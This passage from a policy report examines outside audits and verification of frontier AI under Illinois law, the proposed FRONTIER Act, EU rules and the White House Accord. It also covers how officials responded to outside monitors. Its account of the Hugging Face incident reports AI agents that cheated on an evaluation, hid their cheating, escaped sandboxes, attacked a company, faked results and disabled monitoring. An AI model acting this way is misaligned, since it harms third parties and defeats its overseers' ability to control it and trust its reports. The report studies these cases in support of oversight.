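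Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum fine for a first violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. A company is more likely to comply to avoid the embarrassment of being the only one without an auditor than to avoid the fine.

The Act also protects employees who report violations in good faith. An auditor may need their help, because company records might not show that staff ignore a procedure.

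### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it is not law.

The bill would require two kinds of outside check. As in Illinois, large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The verifier would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

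The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out what happens after an assessment. Suppose a verifier finds that a company's monitoring software misses all sabotage written in one programming language:

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will fix the problem.
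3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether the fix is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It also publishes its own summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Under the bill, the government would have the unredacted report before the developer could ask for any changes. This would be a large change from current practice. METR sends companies a draft before it publishes, and its own accounts show that drafts change during this exchange.

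A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an order based on a preliminary finding would last up to 45 days, and one based on a full finding would last up to 90 days and could be renewed.

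The public might learn much less. The bill lets a developer redact details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which include monitoring software. The company in the example could redact the name of the programming language, which is sensible until it fixes the flaw, but it might also try to redact any mention of the flaw. It would have to describe and justify each redaction. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad, but the bill doesn't give the verifier that right.

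### Judging whether safeguards are good enough

Under the bill, verifiers must check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is ten lives, so the model would pass if its developer credibly predicted that it would save 11 lives through better medicine. Few people would be comfortable with this result, and the verifier would have to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

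Supporters think specialists will handle this better than legislators. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, Andrew Freedman's nonprofit, wants a competitive market of verifiers who can improve their methods as the technology changes.

Competition could also reward leniency, as it did among Gujarat's auditors, because the developer chooses which verifier to hire. As a partial remedy, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business. The rule might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing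 every conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. These assessments would resemble the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill leaves them to the Under Secretary's discretion and doesn't require them to be random.

The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from models they have assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. People harmed in a catastrophe would therefore have little recourse against a careless verifier. Without some such protection, however, a nonprofit might refuse the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt it.

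### Whether federal rules would replace state ones

The July text would have prohibited states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on AI developers, and Trahan's summary names SB 315 as a target. Illinois would require an auditor for, say, a frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years, but that company falls below the federal bill's spending threshold. If the federal rule had replaced the state one, the company would not have had to hire an auditor.

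Trahan has since changed her position. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. METR needed an invitation from Anthropic to study an early form of this.

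Technology companies object that different state rules would be expensive to follow. Illinois has tried to avoid duplication. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state's emergency management agency must consult the attorney general and identify federal audit rules that are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A company could then satisfy the state's requirement by following those federal rules.

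The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law hard to predict. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

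### Two California bills

The 2025 versions of California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also dealt with outside assessors, but neither would have forced a developer to admit one. Under SB 813, the state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Developers that chose certification would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage, and there was no other penalty for refusing.

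AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, and would have let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A register would help developers find qualified auditors and help the state remove dishonest ones, but it wouldn't give any auditor access to a model.

### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al., *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

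A company that has signed can avoid an outside evaluation by showing that its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or by reporting that it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable in such a small field, but it makes the duty depend partly on how hard the company looks and how it defines "qualified".

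Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the company's documents don't show whether the company complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. An outside monitor could therefore examine a model on the Commission's authority, without the company's invitation.

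The Commission decides whether to use this power, so developers face no regular inspection. It also has no duty to publish what its experts find. Because the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, it may not apply to a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord on 29 September 2026, promising four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves.

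The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company can choose its auditor, what the audit covers and what, if anything, to publish. A short review by a consultancy that sells the company other services might satisfy the Accord's wording.

The Accord gives critics a public promise to cite. The board committee could be useful because an evaluator who reports to independent directors can raise a problem that managers would prefer to ignore. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

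### Government testers without legal powers

Government institutes can depend on cooperation too. The UK's AISI tests unreleased models by agreement with developers and cannot order a company to hand one over. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The report gives no reason from Anthropic, but describes British fears that only the US government would get to review the most advanced models.

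On the same day, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. It was offering access to an outside monitor while withholding access from a government. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but because it had no duty to submit the model, it didn't have to explain them.

American reviews are also voluntary. An executive order of 2 June created a framework for developers to give the government early access to their models, with a central role for the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). Developers can provide a model up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order (Fortune, 2026). The administration has declined to publish the framework, though organisations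 on the left and right have asked it to.

A government tester may also lose the freedom to publish. About a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was still expected to test models and share results within government. A White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda, which doesn't explain the reported pause.

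The reported instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern would justify removing dangerous details from a report, but it is a weaker reason to publish nothing. Outside monitors have an advantage here because an official can't simply order METR to stop publishing.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, and it is now before House committees. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a powerful model for review before releasing it. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. But the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so models could be released without review if the NSA were short of staff.

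Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about tests that need classified knowledge of weapons or hacking. His argument is weaker for work such as METR's study of internal monitoring, which needed access to the company more than to state secrets.

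### What a legal duty would change

SB 315 would require developers to have an outside evaluator, so a developer couldn't respond to a harsh report by refusing all evaluators. It could still replace the one that wrote the report, so each evaluator would still have to worry about losing next year's contract.

The two American models also require different kinds of judgement. A compliance audit is relatively easy to do well, because the auditor compares a written promise with what happened. If the promises are specific, such audits partly answer Cotra's objection that AI companies make few claims definite enough to verify. An assessment of whether safeguards are adequate would come closer to telling the public what it wants to know, but if Cotra is right about the state of the science, licensing the verifier won't make its conclusions reliable. The FRONTIER Act would also require federal minimum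 standards for frameworks, which could stop companies from passing an audit by promising very little.

Formal audits may favour large firms. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would need a government-approved plan, procedures for keeping information secure and enough staff to report at least every six months. A big consultancy could meet these requirements more easily than a nonprofit with a few virologists. The bill would let the consultancy subcontract the specialised work, but the consultancy would sign the final report, so the specialists might lose control over how their findings were presented. Congress's auditors would report each year on barriers to new verifiers and threats to their independence.

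Accenture would be an early test of the rules on auditor independence because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. Both SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for yearly audits bar auditors with a financial interest in the developer. Regulators would have to decide whether the joint group counts as a financial interest. If only shareholdings count, a developer could hire its business partner as its auditor.

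A compulsory report can also be less public than a voluntary one. Illinois exempts some information related to its Act from the state's freedom of information law, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt all assessment reports and supporting materials given to the Under Secretary from the federal freedom of information law. Both would still require a redacted public version. But Anthropic lets METR say publicly whether a redaction was justified, while the FRONTIER Act would have the developer publicly justify redactions and would let the developer impose confidentiality rules on the verifier. If developers stopped admitting METR because they already had a statutory verifier, officials would learn more than they do now, but the public might learn less.

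## When governments have acted on outside findings about AI

British ministers quoted figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), an outside monitor, when they proposed new laws on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in 2025. This is the clearest case of a government acting on an outside count of harm from AI. Officials have also cited METR and Epoch AI, and some have adopted METR's way of measuring, but it is hard to find a decision that would have gone differently without their work.

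Judging whether a monitor changed a decision requires knowing what officials had already learned from the police, a victim or the company. It also helps to check whose definition the officials used.

### How the IWF counts AI-generated images

The IWF is a charity founded in 1996, and technology companies provide most of its money. Its analysts search for child abuse images online, assess reports from the public and ask hosting companies to remove illegal material.

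The analysts use British law to decide what to count. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which include computer-made images that look like photographs. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers other images, such as drawings. The analysts also grade severity from A to C, as courts do when they sentence offenders.

For its report *How AI Is Being Used to Create Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2023), the IWF examined one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and concluded that 2,978 were, 2,562 of them under the 1978 Act and 416 under the 2009 Act. The total posted was almost seven times the number found to be criminal, so readers need to know which figure a headline uses. Neither figure shows how common such images were elsewhere.

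The IWF confirmed 51 reports of AI-generated abuse images in 2023 and 245 in 2024. These totals are better evidence that the problem was real than of how fast it was growing, because one report may concern a web page with a single image or with thousands, and more searching by analysts can raise the total.

### Britain's new offences and the rule on testing

In February 2025 the Home Office announced that it would make it illegal to possess, create or distribute AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years. It would also extend a ban on guides to child abuse to cover guides to making these images with AI. Both changes went into the Crime and Policing Bill.

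The images were already illegal, but the law did not fully cover the tools and the guides. The IWF's 2023 report had described offenders sharing both. Ministers also had other evidence of the crime. In October 2024, for example, a court in Bolton jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to make abuse images. Police evidence might eventually have led to the same law, but the IWF added an estimate of the crime's scale and an early description of what the law had missed.

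In November 2025 the UK government proposed a power to authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images. Under the law at the time, a tester who produced such an image risked committing a crime, even if the aim was to improve the model's safeguards. The announcement cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, which counted 199 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2024 and 426 in the same period of 2025.

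This rule resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it protects testers from prosecution, which no company could promise. The rule gave testers permission but, as first proposed, did not require developers to let them examine unreleased models.

### Why officials trust a charity funded by industry

The companies that fund the IWF can't soften the definition it uses, because Parliament wrote it. Police and prosecutors can look at the same image and decide whether the IWF's analysts classified it correctly. This makes the IWF's work much easier to check than a judgement about whether an AI agent intended to deceive someone.

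The IWF has also accepted outside scrutiny. In 2013 Ken Macdonald, a former director of public prosecutions, audited its work against human rights law and recommended that a retired judge inspect it. One of its public mistakes came in 2008, when it put a Wikipedia page about an album on its blocking list, then reversed the decision within days after objections.

The Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) funders usually benefit from accurate work, since they don't want illegal images on their services. The IWF mostly counts crimes by users, whereas METR reports on the companies that give it access. The IWF would face a conflict more like METR's if it had to report that a member company's own image generator was producing illegal images.

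### Capability figures in official reports

The UK's AI Security Institute has adopted METR's unit of measurement, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in 2025. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that year, the institute measured the difficulty of hacking tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimated that the length of task AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. It based this estimate on its own tasks and results. The institute has ties to METR, though, since it provides some of METR's funding.

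More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from representatives of over 30 countries. According to the report, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure matches METR's 80% time horizon for the best models of late 2025, whereas most headlines used the 50% horizon of several hours. The report also uses Epoch AI's data on the computing power developers use for training. It makes no policy recommendations, so these figures could inform governments without committing them to anything.

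Industry representatives also cite outside findings to legislators. In June 2026 Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, told a House subcommittee about an evaluation by the UK institute and a capability forecast co-written by Apollo Research's chief executive (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). This shows little more than that the work was cited, since a witness chooses the evidence that suits his argument.

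None of the laws in Illinois, California, New York or the EU uses a time horizon to decide which developers it covers. Illinois uses revenue, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI estimates this number for many models, but the developer knows it more exactly.

Legislators have good reason not to base laws on the time horizon. If a law applied to any model with a 50% horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt under METR's usual scoring rule, which gave 11.3 hours, but covered if METR left out runs in which the model cheated, which gave 71 hours. A company's legal duties would depend on a scoring choice that METR itself considered unsettled.

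The US government has preferred its own measure. The executive order of 2 June set up a classified government benchmark (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Because the benchmark is secret, outside monitors can't compare their results with it or point out its mistakes.

### What officials did before METR's report on Hugging Face

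The attack on Hugging Face led to METR's most influential investigation, but officials began to respond more than a month before METR published it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| Within days | House members propose two bills on dangerous AI models |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to Sam Altman |
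| 24 August | Alabama announces a subpoena to OpenAI |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports |

Henrys reports in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* that one of the bills, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. The other would require independent security audits, and its details match the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, so they had almost certainly been preparing it for some time. Before the announcement, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency. The attack fits Kingdon's account of how a sudden event draws attention to existing proposals.

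The state attorneys general relied on what the companies had disclosed. Alabama's subpoena defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by reference to OpenAI's own blog post (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced the investigation two days before METR's report (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Six of the subpoena's sixteen requests repeat the states' letter of 3 August almost word for word, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*.

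Alabama also asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern, which an outside monitor can't demand. The names could help investigators find witnesses, but could also expose employees who had expected their complaints to stay private.

Officials still lacked important facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) presents the states' case, which begins with the claim that OpenAI "released" an experimental model. METR's report later showed that most of the agents had run on an internal research model.

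Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 actions the attackers took between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. METR and Redwood Research had read OpenAI's transcripts, so they could also tell officials about the agents' motives.

Independent researchers continued their work after August and found further incidents that they said OpenAI had known about and kept quiet, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). These discoveries made it harder to treat the Hugging Face incident as an isolated accident. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry into OpenAI in September as more incidents emerged, which suggests that outsiders helped to widen official interest even though they had not started it.

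### METR and Apollo Research in the Senate

Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September. The witness list in *Rogue AI* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026) includes METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined an invitation. The senators therefore heard about the attack from people whom OpenAI had allowed to examine the evidence, rather than from OpenAI itself.

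Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation. If so, roughly 12% joined the unauthorised message board and 7% took part in the attack. He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, and that the break-in was "actually just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal". In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have been observed to do.

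Hobbhahn warned that the tools for detecting deceptive models were falling behind. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they did not fully understand.

Some of the evidence in Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) came from an AI developer, Anthropic. Hobbhahn cites Anthropic's figures that Claude made the training code for a small model 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, and its estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. These figures are relevant, but when an independent witness repeats a company's numbers, listeners may assume that someone independent has checked them.

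In *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, Krishnan (2026) reports that several lawmakers backed Painter's call for more public reporting of incidents. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public. METR helped frame the discussion of these points.

Its influence on the proposed remedies is less clear. Hawley mainly wanted companies to pay for damage their AI causes, as the makers of other faulty products do. That idea came from ordinary product liability law, and another witness, the law professor Paul Ohm, was better placed to explain it. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that strict rules would help China catch up. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

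### Where California's count of 80 came from

California sued OpenAI on 16 November in the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). California says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The lawsuit also mentions incidents that outsiders discovered, but the total came from OpenAI.

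The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR's count covers more companies and a wider range of behaviour than California's count of 80, which covers only one company, so the difference between the two is not the number of incidents METR missed.

Descriptions of the 80 cases have also varied. A loss of control during testing isn't necessarily a cyberattack, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed attacks. The attorney general's office has also called the Hugging Face case "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Readers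 can't judge which description is more accurate until OpenAI or the state publishes the list.

Bonta could get the number because he had legal powers. He opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena. But the state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies that it stonewalled and says it briefed Bonta's office several times.

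Much of the rest of the complaint also uses OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the independent report on the attack as evidence of the company's openness. A developer can therefore use an outside investigation to defend itself, even in a case where the state relies on outsiders' discoveries.

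Outside researchers may still have affected what OpenAI disclosed. CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reports that AI companies often revealed such incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when it isn't sure an incident is significant. Hiding incidents is riskier for a company when researchers can find some of them on their own.

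California's legal definitions did not come from the monitors. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Bonta instead used the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than modern AI.

In the lawsuit, the state asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for many more violations, for example by counting misleading statements. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

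The lawsuit could also produce evidence that METR could not obtain. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, said this might give a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI had kept its safeguards and its earlier training incidents outside METR's investigation, but a judge could order it to disclose records about both. Much of this evidence may stay private if the parties settle before trial. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

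### The federal response

Congress became most alarmed about AI in September after a developer's employee resigned, not after a monitor published a finding. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* traces the alarm to Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei called for a slower pace. An insider can attract this kind of attention without a measurement or a definition, though the attention may fade sooner.

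President Trump rejected the case for new controls, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against emergency legislation. Federal reviews of new models and the White House Accord stayed voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could compel companies to provide evidence but may take years.

Senators pressed the White House again on 18 November, citing different evidence. Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the head of its AI task force that cyber threats were outpacing the country's defences, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). They cited AI's discovery of flaws in a common programming language and a case reported by the AI company Cohere, in which a Chinese-developed model tried to connect to a server in China during a test.

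Cantwell also wants federal agencies and the national laboratories to lead testing of frontier models, as she said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Officials who accept the monitors' warnings may therefore build a government service to do similar work.

Two experts, whose argument Common Dreams reported, pointed out that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. METR could then have sought the transcripts it was missing in August under a legal order.
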